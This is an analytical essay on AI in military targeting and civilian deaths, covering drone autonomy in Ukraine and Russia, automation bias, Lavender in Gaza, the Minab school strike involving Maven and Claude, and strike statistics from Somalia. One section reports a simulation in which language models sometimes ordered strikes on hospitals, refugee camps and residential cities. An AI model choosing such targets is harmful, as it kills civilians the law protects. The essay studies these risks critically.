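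Civilians are in most danger when fighters disguise themselves as civilians. A classifier that looks for rifles and uniforms will then miss more fighters, and the army may respond by lowering the threshold for flagging someone as a combatant. Suppose a town of 1,000 people has 20 combatants, and the lower threshold raises detection from 90% to 95% but doubles the share of civilians wrongly flagged from 10% to 20%. The software then finds one more combatant and flags 98 more civilians. Soldiers under attack from men in civilian clothes also catch more fighters and misidentify more civilians when they begin to suspect everybody, but one officer can lower the software's threshold for a whole army in an afternoon.

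### One mistake in every copy

Because copies of a program don't differ the way soldiers do, they are more likely to all make the same mistake. If 1,000 soldiers on separate patrols each met a farmer carrying an unusual tool, and one soldier in a hundred mistook it for a rifle and shot, about ten farmers would die. If 1,000 identical drones were sent instead, with a 1% chance that a software flaw made them misread the tool, the expected number of deaths would still be ten. But nobody would die in 99 cases out of 100, and in the other case all 1,000 farmers could. Real drones would see the tool from different distances and in different light, so their errors would not match quite as closely.

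Identical machines tend to make the same mistakes, so a short trial is weaker evidence about a fleet of them than its success count suggests. A thousand flights over the same fields in the same season repeat much the same test. An army could collect an excellent record there, then move the drones somewhere with different farm tools, which the drones might mistake for weapons. An enemy who finds a trick that fools one machine can also use it against every copy.

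*Machine Failing* (2024) covers four cases, including the Vincennes's destruction of an Iranian airliner. In all four, software decisions that senior procurement officials and contractors made long before anyone used the system were central to the risk of an accident. The people using the systems also made mistakes, but training one ship's crew better would not have removed a design fault from other ships.

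Copying also lets engineers correct a flaw in every machine once they find it. The correction doesn't fade, unlike the US military's lessons about checkpoints in Iraq. But someone has to notice the flaw first, which is difficult when a drone sends back no video and its victims live behind enemy lines.

Human errors aren't fully independent either. In Uruzgan, the drone crew, the ground commander and the helicopter pilots all had the same false belief about one convoy. The difference is partly scale. Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that more than 100,000 people were using the system by September 2026. They don't all use it to pick targets, but a bad label in a shared system can reach far more units than one confused radio call.

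### Language models that chose hospitals

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, raise a slightly different problem because armies want them to suggest what to attack as well as to recognise things. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1 in a simulated air war. In each simulation, one model played all six countries for 14 turns, choosing up to three actions per country each turn. The 30 available actions included diplomacy, cyber operations and 15 kinds of strike. Five of the strikes had military targets, five had targets with both civilian and military uses, such as bridges and power stations, and five had plainly civilian targets: a commercial airport, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential city.

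Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each model. Gemini-2.5 ordered at least one strike on a civilian target in 16.7% of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and LLaMA-3.1 in 66.7%. These are shares of simulations, not of targets. LLaMA averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90, out of a maximum of 252 actions. A program choosing at random would have ordered about 42 civilian strikes. The models clearly avoided civilian targets most of the time, but a human commander who ordered even occasional strikes on refugee camps would be committing war crimes.

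The target list identified the hospital as a hospital, so the benchmark measures whether models will attack civilians, not whether they can recognise them. It bears directly on Arkin's hope that machines without anger would behave better, since these models had no motive of revenge and still sometimes chose the hospital. The strikes also became more harmful as the simulated war went on. Drinkall gave every civilian or mixed-use target an expected number of civilian casualties, based on records of real attacks, and the average for the chosen targets rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

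The experiment had no human control group. Officers given the same list might have ordered more civilian strikes or none at all, and Drinkall recommends comparing them with the models. He also warns that the list may have encouraged aggression because half its options were strikes. All three models were public versions without military training, and newer ones have since replaced them. The experiment is still useful as a method, since the large gap between LLaMA and Gemini suggests that an army's choice of model could matter a lot. It is much weaker evidence of what a system bought in late 2026 would do.

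### The swarm near Bakhmut

In 2024 Ukraine sent ten small drones towards the front near Bakhmut in what their maker called "Terminator Mode". Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the drone maker who told New Scientist about the test in June 2026, said the operators had no connection to the drones and could not see any video. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." People later flew other drones over the area and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

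The drones did not have to distinguish combatants from civilians, because people had already done so when they chose the area. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), the drones had instructions to destroy everything they encountered. If only soldiers were there, the drones could not mistake a civilian for a soldier. That may be a fair assumption about open ground between two armies, but some residents of frontline towns refuse to leave, and the drones had no instruction to spare them.

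The test also can't give us an error rate, because nobody watched the attacks and the drones that came afterwards could only show what was still visible. Kokhanovskyy sells this technology and wants Ukraine to relax its rules, which prohibit fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack. Small Wars Journal describes the test as a one-off. The Ukrainian drone companies that spoke to Military Times said they always leave the final decision to an operator, and one representative said this was to protect civilians.

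### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men, Oleksiy Svirin and Roman Karpiy. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises what Ukrainian officials and drone experts told the New York Times, which investigated the attack. The drone was a Molniya, a cheap model that looks like a toy aeroplane. It flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Investigators who took such drones apart found a camera and a small Nvidia computer but no antenna for receiving an operator's commands.

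According to these experts, people and software chose the target in stages:

1. An operator programmed the drone to fly to a particular place, in this case the petrol station.
2. On the way, the drone compared the ground below with stored images of the terrain to stay on course.
3. When it got close, its software looked for a kind of object that it had learned to recognise, such as propane tanks, and picked one to hit.

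The drone did not reach the tanks. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) reports that it hit a wall and exploded early, spraying fragments. Moffett (2026) writes in *Faster, not wiser* that the three civilians killed were running for shelter.

The drone's recognition software may therefore have worked perfectly. As far as anyone knows, it wasn't looking for people, so it did not mistake the three victims for soldiers. The drone flew into a wall, which also happens with human pilots. More accurate recognition would not have saved the victims, and if the drone had hit the propane tanks, it might have killed more people. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim".

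That category was a poor guide to what the drone could lawfully attack. Fuel that supplies an army can be a military target, but a propane tank looks the same whoever uses it. Moffett argues that treating every fuel container as a target probably amounts to a war crime. If he is right, people made the most important error before launch, when they sent the drone to a city petrol station. Whether the deaths count as collateral damage also depends on whether the tanks were a military target.

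A human pilot with a working video link might have seen people running and turned away. We can't be sure, because the Russian pilots in Kherson dropped explosives on people they saw running.

The evidence also has weaknesses. It comes mainly from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia, and although the newspaper's reporters saw the computers inside two other drones, its article did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three. The description does fit earlier Ukrainian sightings. Zakharchenko (2026), in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia*, had reported large numbers of AI-controlled drones over the city three days earlier, and Ukraine says Russia had been testing them there since May. The computers cost a few hundred dollars each. Nvidia doesn't sell them in Russia, but buyers can get them from resellers, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous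 Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*. Any fault in the navigation or target software was presumably in every drone running that version.

### Ramos on reading intent

In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ray Ramos recalls an order he gave in August 2009, while leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, that wounded two of his own side. His men had been fighting in the mountains of Khowst for twenty hours, and radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it, so he let them fire, and they hit the wrong place. A bullet wounded one Ranger, and a ricochet nearly blinded another.

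He concludes that machines should not make such decisions, at least in close combat on the ground. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, he writes, and a figure at a window might be hanging up washing or getting ready to shoot. Soldiers work out which it is from behaviour, context and social cues, while software only compares patterns of pixels with patterns it has learned. He writes that "AI computes; it does not judge," and he thinks more data and computing power won't change that.

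Under the law of war, civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in fighting, so whether a soldier may shoot someone depends on what that person is doing and why. Two people who look identical in a photograph can have different legal status, and a person's status can change within a day. Better recognition of objects such as shovels and rifles therefore can't fully solve the problem of telling who is a lawful target.

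But Ramos's own story is awkward evidence for human judgement, because he had experienced soldiers, good optics and several sources of information, and the result was still friendly fire. The soldiers in Kunar also misjudged the intent of the children they watched cutting grass. Ramos admits that AI which combined the sensor feeds and pointed out contradictions might have changed the outcome in Khowst. That supports giving a platoon leader a decision-support system, but it is little evidence of what an autonomous weapon would have done.

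Ramos's claim that AI "structurally" cannot do what a person does in close combat goes further than his evidence. Knowing that software works by comparing patterns doesn't tell us how often it is right, which is what matters to the person at the window. Researchers could test this by showing soldiers and software the same recordings of ambiguous scenes, where the truth was later established, and counting the mistakes of both. None of the tests described above did this. Until somebody does, Ramos can't show that software will always be worse at reading intent, and supporters of autonomous weapons can't show that it is already good enough.

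Ramos himself accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace. Intent matters less there because an attacker can learn most of what it needs to know from an object's type and movement. A missile flying at a ship, for example, can be identified as hostile without judging anyone's intent. Civilians are also rarer in these places, so even a moderately good classifier produces few false positives. Sparrow made a similar concession about submarines and tanks.

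These conditions don't always hold, though. Fishing boats and merchant ships use the open sea, and airliners share the sky with bombers. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* recounts how a Patriot air-defence system in Iraq classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile in 2003, and the battery fired, killing both men on board. The Tornado was not broadcasting the signal that should have identified it as friendly. Even in the air, where identifying a target should need little judgement, the system depended on a signal from the aircraft.

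## People who approve targets chosen by machines

The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had a crew who could have stopped it from firing. Most AI in targeting today is decision-support software, which also leaves the final decision to an officer. The number of civilians such attacks will kill therefore depends on how often the officer catches the software's mistakes and how often the officer overrules it when it is right, so the accuracy of the software or the officer alone isn't enough to predict it.

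### Trusting a wrong machine and ignoring a right one

Automation bias, or trusting a machine's output too readily, can lead people to act on bad advice, such as attacking a car that software has wrongly marked as hostile. It can also lead them to do nothing because no alarm went off, as when an officer doesn't look for children because the software hasn't flagged any. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's output in favour of one's own judgement even when the machine is more reliable. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) point out in *What is Human in Judgment?* that this aversion can do just as much damage.

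One example is the USS Vincennes. On 3 July 1988 this American cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that fighter jets also used. The ship's Aegis combat system, which tracks aircraft by radar, recorded that the plane was climbing and transmitting a civilian code. But the crew became convinced it was an F-14 fighter descending towards them. The captain fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on the airliner.

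Kahn and colleagues slightly overstate what Aegis did when they write that it correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this. Aegis had the right altitudes and the right code, but the crew had to work out from them what kind of aircraft it was. The screens didn't show directly whether a plane was climbing or descending, so an operator had to compare successive altitude readings during a gunfight. One operator also picked up a military code, probably from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas. O'Connor (2026) recalls in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that investigators blamed human error by overwhelmed personnel. That is fair, but a better screen might have saved the airliner.

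In the Patriot shootdowns, the system misidentified the aircraft and the crews accepted its identification. It identified the Tornado as a radar-homing missile, so the first crew thought they were its target. A British inquiry found that they had about a minute to decide, and that their training had focused on generic threats rather than spotting false alarms. Ten days later, on 2 April 2003, another Patriot battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot.

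Ordering crews to trust the computer either more or less would not work as a general rule, because less trust might have saved the three airmen and more might have saved the airliner. A crew needs some way to tell, within that minute, whether a particular output is likely to be wrong.

### Experiments on people advised by machines

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which people were bad at judging a robot's advice. The researchers reminded the 135 participants that mistakes could kill children, then had them play a simulated drone operator for 12 rounds. In each round, participants saw eight greyscale images for about two thirds of a second each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol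 it had carried. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed, and the participant answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile. Participants were not told that the robot disagreed at random in half of the rounds.

When the robot agreed, participants kept their answer 98.8% of the time. When it disagreed, they changed their identification in 58.3% of cases and reversed their decision about whether to kill in 61.9%. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but their answers after the robot disagreed were right only 53.8% of the time.

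If first answers were as accurate in the rounds where the robot disagreed as in the others, these figures imply that participants abandoned roughly 53% of their correct answers and 72% of their wrong ones. They had some sense of when they were wrong, but not enough to keep most of their correct answers. Those who gave in had been less sure of their first answers (49 on a scale of 100, against 66 for those who held out) and were no surer afterwards, so they seem to have followed the robot without being persuaded by it.

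The experiment deliberately made the robot useless, so deferring to it was likely to reduce accuracy. If the robot had instead been right 90% of the time, independently of the participant, and people had given in at the same rates, they would have been right about 86% of the time. That is much better than the 72% they managed alone, though worse than always obeying the robot. Deferring can therefore save or kill people, depending on how good the software is. The participants couldn't judge how good the robot was because nobody told them which earlier answers had been correct, and officers often don't find out either.

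Holbrook and colleagues tested memory of a fleeting image and did not try to imitate real targeting, in which an officer with a recording can usually look again. Whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen made no difference, and in a second experiment participants trusted the most humanlike robot only modestly more than the least humanlike one. So an army probably can't solve the problem just by making its software look less like a person.

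Experience with AI seems to matter more. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave an identification task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. This suggests that a short introductory course could do harm if it leaves officers just confident enough to stop checking the machine's advice. Answers also depended on the difficulty of the task and on whether the adviser was described as highly competent or less so.

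Very few studies have tested people with military training. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Each person identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less prone to the two biases, and their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated.

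That is encouraging, but the cadets were volunteers, 45% of those invited, who typically spent 12 minutes on the survey for a tiny amount of course credit. The civilians answered before mid-2023, when fewer people had used AI chatbots, so some of the difference may come from the date rather than from military education. The experiment also doesn't show how the cadets would behave as tired officers with hundreds of targets to approve overnight.

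In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions with an ethical dilemma, people were openly suspicious of a robot adviser. One participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None mentioned following the robot blindly, but few people would admit to that, and Holbrook's participants showed their deference through what they did rather than what they wrote. The suspicion was also about moral advice, and an officer who would never let a computer decide whether killing is justified may still accept an on-screen label that identifies a building as a naval depot.

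People can become worse at catching software's mistakes as the software improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more errors of automation bias when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software proposes 1,000 targets and is wrong about 100 of them. Officers who distrust it catch 80 of the mistakes, so 20 wrong attacks go ahead. An improved version is wrong about only 25, but the officers have come to rely on it and catch just five, so 20 wrong attacks still go ahead.

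### Lavender in Gaza

The most disputed example of such a pair involves Lavender, which Israel used in Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 2023. The main account is an April 2024 article in +972 Magazine by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza on how likely they were to be a militant and, at its peak, marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found that about 90% had links with Hamas. The army then approved general use of the list.

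The 10% error rate must be the share of people on Lavender's list who were wrongly flagged. Gaza had more than two million residents, so wrongly flagging a tenth of its civilians would have put about 200,000 innocent people on a list that had only 37,000 names. If the sample was typical, about 3,700 of the people listed had no real connection with an armed group.

Even the 90% figure depends on what the checkers counted as correct. The officers told Abraham that Lavender sometimes picked out police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name, and people using a phone that had once belonged to one. A checker might reasonably record some of them as "linked to Hamas", but the law of war protects a policeman or a cousin who takes no part in the fighting. The share of people on the list whom Israel could lawfully attack may therefore have been well below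 90%. The length of the list also depended on how high a score commanders chose to require.

Abraham's sources said that they spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. At that speed, one officer could review all 37,000 names in roughly five working weeks. In 20 seconds an officer might notice a woman's voice on a recording, but couldn't find out whether a man was a fighter or a fighter's brother.

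The sources also said that the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and more than 100 for some senior commanders. These limits could do far more harm than the errors in the list. In 100 attacks on supposed junior militants, a 10% error rate would mean 10 wrongly chosen men, while a limit of 15 would allow up to 1,500 bystanders to die. Actual deaths per attack were presumably often below the limit. But software that made no errors would have spared only the 10 men and whoever was near them, and the same limit would still have applied to the other 90 attacks.

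The Israeli military denied much of this. It said it did not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and check that it was lawful. Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports of approvals in seconds were probably wrong. They cite later reporting by the Washington Post, and attribute how Israel used Lavender to the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept.

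Abraham's account relies on anonymous officers, and outsiders can't check how typical their experience was. But the military's answer mostly describes its rules, and a rule requiring an independent examination doesn't show how long officers spent on one. Both sides could be partly right if practice varied between units or changed during the war.

The officers said that the army did not require them to check why Lavender had picked someone. If their account is accurate, automation bias is the wrong name for what happened, because an officer who skips a check for that reason isn't necessarily overestimating the computer. Commanders knew the approximate error rate, accepted it, and organised the work so that nobody had time to correct the software's mistakes. Because the procedure let those mistakes through, training officers to be more sceptical would have helped little without also giving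 them more time and permission to say no.

### How the school in Minab stayed on a target list

The American strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026 began with a mistake more than ten years old. The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) still listed the building, once part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base, as a military target. Between 2013 and 2016 the Iranians had fenced it off from the base, opened three public entrances, removed the watchtowers, marked out a sports field and painted the walls blue and pink, according to an analysis of satellite images by The New York Times (2026).

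At least one American analyst had noticed the change and recorded it in 2019, but in a digital intelligence tool with no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises an investigation by the Los Angeles Times. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates, and the Pentagon has been trying to replace it for years. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. In Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), an American official says that the people who developed the targets did not know the building was a school.

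Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had other chances to find out. Military databases contained warnings that information about possible targets in Iran was badly out of date, Cohen reports for CNN in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Two of his sources said senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes for "expediency". The warnings were part of the platform staff used to prepare targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The military also has an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone used it for the school.

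The first bombs hit Tehran at about 9:40 that morning. Teachers in Minab began phoning parents to collect their children, and some parents had already arrived when at least two missiles struck. The evidence points to Tomahawk cruise missiles, which fly to coordinates that people have entered. There was no pilot overhead who might have noticed children in the yard.

Nobody has established exactly how many people died. The published counts differ partly because the blasts left many bodies unrecognisable, and because Iran shut down the internet and kept most foreign journalists out.

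| Count | Dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian officials, March 2026 | At least 175 | Most |
| Iranian state media, as CNN gave its figures in July | 182 | 168 |
| Prosecutor in Minab, April | 156 | 120 |
| Airwars | 157 to 168 | At least 123 |

According to other reports, state media gave 168 as the total number of dead, so CNN probably mistook that figure for the number of children. The prosecutor's count of 156, which includes an unborn child, replaced that total. Airwars (2026), a London organisation that investigates civilian harm, identified all 157 people in its minimum count by name, so 157 is the safest minimum. Every child it identified was 13 or younger.

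### What Maven and Claude did

The Pentagon used its targeting software, Maven, throughout the opening attack. Maven combines satellite images, radar and intelligence reports, and it included Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic. Accounts differ on what Maven and Claude did. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* reports that during the planning Maven suggested targets, ranked them by importance and supplied coordinates. The New York Times reports that Claude helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not create targets directly, and that officers at Central Command produced the school's coordinates from the DIA's old data.

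Most of the officials who spoke to reporters blame people. The New York Times' sources thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake. A former senior defence official told the Washington Post he would be surprised if the site wasn't already on a target list, since the United States had been preparing for war with Iran for decades. Albergotti (2026) adds in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, while fixed sites like this one come from lists people have compiled over the years. He thinks AI would have been unlikely to make the same error, because a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

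These officials spoke anonymously, and some may have wanted to defend an expensive system. But the evidence so far fits their version, because the wrong label existed before Maven did. O'Connor, however, mentions reports in which officials blame over-reliance on AI as well as old intelligence and ignored warnings. Nobody has publicly shown that Maven proposed the school as a target, or that Claude processed anything about it.

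Maven may still have made the old mistake more dangerous. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* suggests that if the software took in the DIA's label without checking it, it may have given the label "a false aura of analytical confidence". An officer looking at a ranked list can't easily see that one entry's label dates from before the building became a school. If that happened at Minab, the officers who approved the target showed automation bias towards a system that was repeating an old human error.

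The software also affected how much time people had. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many people worked in parallel and had prepared most targets in advance, so this average doesn't show how long anyone spent on a decision. But planners had added hundreds of sites in the last weeks, and people familiar with the process told the Washington Post that older targets may not have been rechecked. Before 2026, Maven had already allowed a US Army unit to do with 20 people the work that took a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war, according to Kahn and colleagues. A smaller team costs less, but fewer people look at each target, and someone on a larger team might have known about the school.

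Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the people reviewing targets have so little time that mistakes are bound to happen. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September also warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

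It isn't obvious that this target required such haste. In Kabul in 2021 the Americans thought a bomber was driving towards the airport, but the target in Minab was a building and could not move. Commanders presumably wanted to hit as much as possible before Iran could react, but by July Cooper was reporting that his forces had mostly run out of designated targets. A day spent checking the old entries against current satellite images would have been a minor delay.

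### Human, machine or procedural error at Minab

The history of American air strikes supports those who don't want to blame AI. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because the CIA had used outdated maps and mistaken the building for an arms agency. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his staff were overstretched. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) groups Minab with the attacks on the hospital in Kunduz and the family in Kabul, which US forces carried out before language models were used in targeting.

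People also made several separate mistakes at Minab. Whoever maintained the entry failed to update it, and if Cohen's sources are right, senior commanders knew that some of their information was old and went ahead. As on the Vincennes, a computer held correct information that people disregarded. But the sailors on the Vincennes believed they knew better than the computer, or had misread it, while the commanders seem to have had no particular belief about the age of this building's entry. They wanted the targets quickly. Neither automation bias nor algorithm aversion describes their decision very well.

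Procedure explains more. The analyst in 2019 did the job correctly, but the information went into a tool that the target developers didn't use. Commanders could bypass the warnings, and one of the checks was optional. The school could stay on the list without any one person misjudging it, because nobody was required to look at it again. Human Rights Watch concluded that the military had not taken all feasible precautions. Just Security likewise finds it hard to reconcile the use of such old information with the duty to verify, since the target was a fixed building whose new use was visible in commercial satellite images. Who is legally and morally responsible is a separate question.

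The cuts to civilian protection staff may have contributed. They stopped the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence from updating the lists of schools, hospitals and other places that forces must not attack, according to Wes Bryant, who worked there. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm shrank from ten people to one. But Bryant says the lists were already out of date when he worked at the Pentagon, and the analyst's note had been in the wrong tool since 2019. The centre dates from late 2022, so its staff had roughly two years before the cuts to find the note, and apparently didn't.

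Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon has developed an AI assistant to replace some of the lost staff and speed up the work. Software could help. The Decoder describes a proposal to compare the target database automatically with public services such as Google Maps and send anything odd to a person. That check would take few resources and might well have found the school.

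Besides the analyst, a separate surveillance tool had picked up the changes at the school's site, a source told CNN, but its findings never reached the target database either. Another detector would have helped only if its warning had gone to the right people and they had been unable to ignore it. It would be better to block any target with an old entry until someone has looked at a recent image of it. Arkin's ethical governor similarly withholds fire when certainty is too low. But senior commanders in a hurry might override the block on old entries too.

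Larry Lewis, who led much of CNA's work on civilian casualties, told O'Connor that AI which just copies existing military tasks can speed up errors that come from unchecked assumptions. He said militaries don't get features that would prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them. He thinks the biggest risk is that no one checks the result afterwards, and that this matters more than whether a person or a machine decides. Without those checks, an army can't know whether its tools are making things better or worse.

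The military's review of the Minab strike has been slow. Within a week, the military had completed the first two stages of its usual damage assessment, which showed that the United States was responsible. By early July, nobody had ordered the third stage, in which analysts go through all the available intelligence. One American official told CNN that a separate investigation had replaced it. Central Command has had that investigation's report since April. The Pentagon accepted responsibility for the Kabul strike and gave details in less than a month, but it had still not released its findings on Minab by 26 November 2026, almost nine months after the strike.

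## Harm per attack and total harm

Investigators can learn how a mistake happened from a single strike, like the one on Minab, but not whether an army that uses targeting software kills more civilians than it did before. Finding that out takes figures for many attacks. Some people who quote such figures mean the average harm per attack, and others mean the total harm from all attacks, which a new weapon can raise even while it lowers the average.

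### Three numbers multiplied together

The number of civilians that an armed force kills in its attacks is

$$D = N \times p \times k$$

where $N$ is the number of attacks, $p$ is the share of attacks that harm civilians, and $k$ is the average number of civilians killed in each of those harmful attacks. Better target recognition mainly lowers $p$, and a smaller bomb mainly lowers $k$. Software that finds targets faster, as Maven did before the opening attack on Iran, tends to raise $N$.

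Suppose an air force makes 100 attacks a year, 20% of which harm civilians, and each harmful attack kills five civilians on average, for a total of 100 deaths a year. It then buys a system that cuts the chance of harm to 10% but finds so many new targets that the air force attacks three times as often. It now kills 300 × 0.1 × 5, or 150, civilians a year. Civilian deaths have risen by 50% even though each attack is half as likely to harm civilians.

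The break-even point in this example is 200 attacks. A system that halves the harm per attack lowers the total only if the number of attacks less than doubles. If a system multiplies the harm per attack by $r$, the total falls only if the number of attacks grows by a factor of less than $1/r$. For example, if the system makes each attack 10% less harmful, an increase of just over 11% in the number of attacks cancels the benefit.

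The average can also improve without any attack becoming safer. Suppose the system leaves the original 100 attacks unchanged, so 20 still harm civilians, but adds 200 attacks on isolated vehicles. If 10 of those harm civilians, the air force now harms civilians in 30 of 300 attacks. As in the previous example, the chance of harm has fallen from 20% to 10% and the toll has risen to 150, but this time the software has not protected anyone. Someone who saw only the averages could not tell the two cases apart.

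Harm per attack is the right thing to compare when an attack will happen whichever weapon the air force uses, but total harm matters once the weapon itself changes the number of attacks.

Total civilian deaths can be a misleading measure of how careful a campaign is, as American operations in Pakistan and Yemen show. *Rethinking the Drone War* (Lewis and Vavrichek, 2016) used minimum counts by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British media organisation, up to the summer of 2014. By these counts, the United States had killed 416 civilians in Pakistan and 152 in Yemen. The total was nearly three times as high in Pakistan mostly because there had been 384 operations there, compared with 176 in Yemen. Civilians were killed in 19% of operations in Pakistan and 15% in Yemen, and the operations that killed civilians killed an average of 5.6 in both countries.

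Attacks can become more frequent without each one becoming more dangerous. The United States carried out few strikes in Pakistan before 2008, but 64% of them killed civilians. That share fell to 34% in 2008 and 2009 and to about 13% from 2010, when the number of strikes peaked.

### Maven in Somalia

The best-known attempt to measure what AI targeting did to civilians concerns Somalia, where the United States has been attacking the armed group al-Shabaab for almost two decades. According to Katrina Manson's book about Project Maven, Maven's image recognition arrived at Baledogle, an airbase used by US special forces, in December 2017. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) used that date and Airwars' records of alleged US strikes in Somalia, which go back to 2007, to compare the two years before Maven with the two years after. Airwars published the investigation with The Intercept. Bot Mutiny's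 *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the figures. The table adds the ratios, and the figures for deaths per harmful strike are approximate.

| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Share of strikes that killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least 1.4 times |
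| Deaths per harmful strike | About 2.7 | About 2.6 or fewer | Slightly lower |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Civilian deaths (minimum) | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |

Most of the rise in civilian deaths came from an increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the higher rate accounts for roughly 19 of the 54 additional deaths. Even the higher rate is uncertain, because Airwars recorded harm in only about nine strikes in the first period and a little over 30 in the second. With numbers this small, chance alone could easily raise the share of strikes that harmed civilians from one in seven to one in five.

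One would expect more strikes if Maven worked as intended, since the Pentagon wanted it to find more targets and speed up attacks, but the rules for strikes also changed. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, US forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Donald Bolduc, the general who then headed US special operations in Africa, said in The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* that the burden of proof for targeting someone had "changed dramatically", which led to strikes that would not have happened before. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors.

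The new rules came about nine months before Maven, so the "before" period includes both strict and loose rules. Strikes were already increasing before Maven arrived. In *Civilian Casualties*, a report archived by Airwars, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted at least 161 strikes in Yemen and Somalia during Trump's first year in office, more than triple the number in the year before. Maven was in Somalia for only the last few weeks of that year. A better comparison would use three periods: before the rule change, between the rule change and Maven, and after Maven.

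Evidence also suggests that such rules matter a great deal by themselves. *Double Standards* (2021) estimates that the near-certainty rule, which President Obama announced in 2013, reduced civilian deaths from US drone strikes in Pakistan by about 12 a month. The drop came roughly two years before the announcement, but senior officials who had carried out the policy confirmed in interviews that it began before it was announced. Other things may have changed in Pakistan at the same time. But if adopting the rule saved close to that many people, dropping it in Somalia could have raised the death toll even if software played no part.

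The biggest obstacle is that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Some of the 153 strikes may have depended on Maven, and others may not have used it at all. Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and calls it "nigh impossible" to establish the role of AI from a large enough set of cases. The headline of his Intercept article, that civilian deaths rose when the US military implemented AI, is accurate about the timing, but many readers will take it to mean that AI caused the rise.

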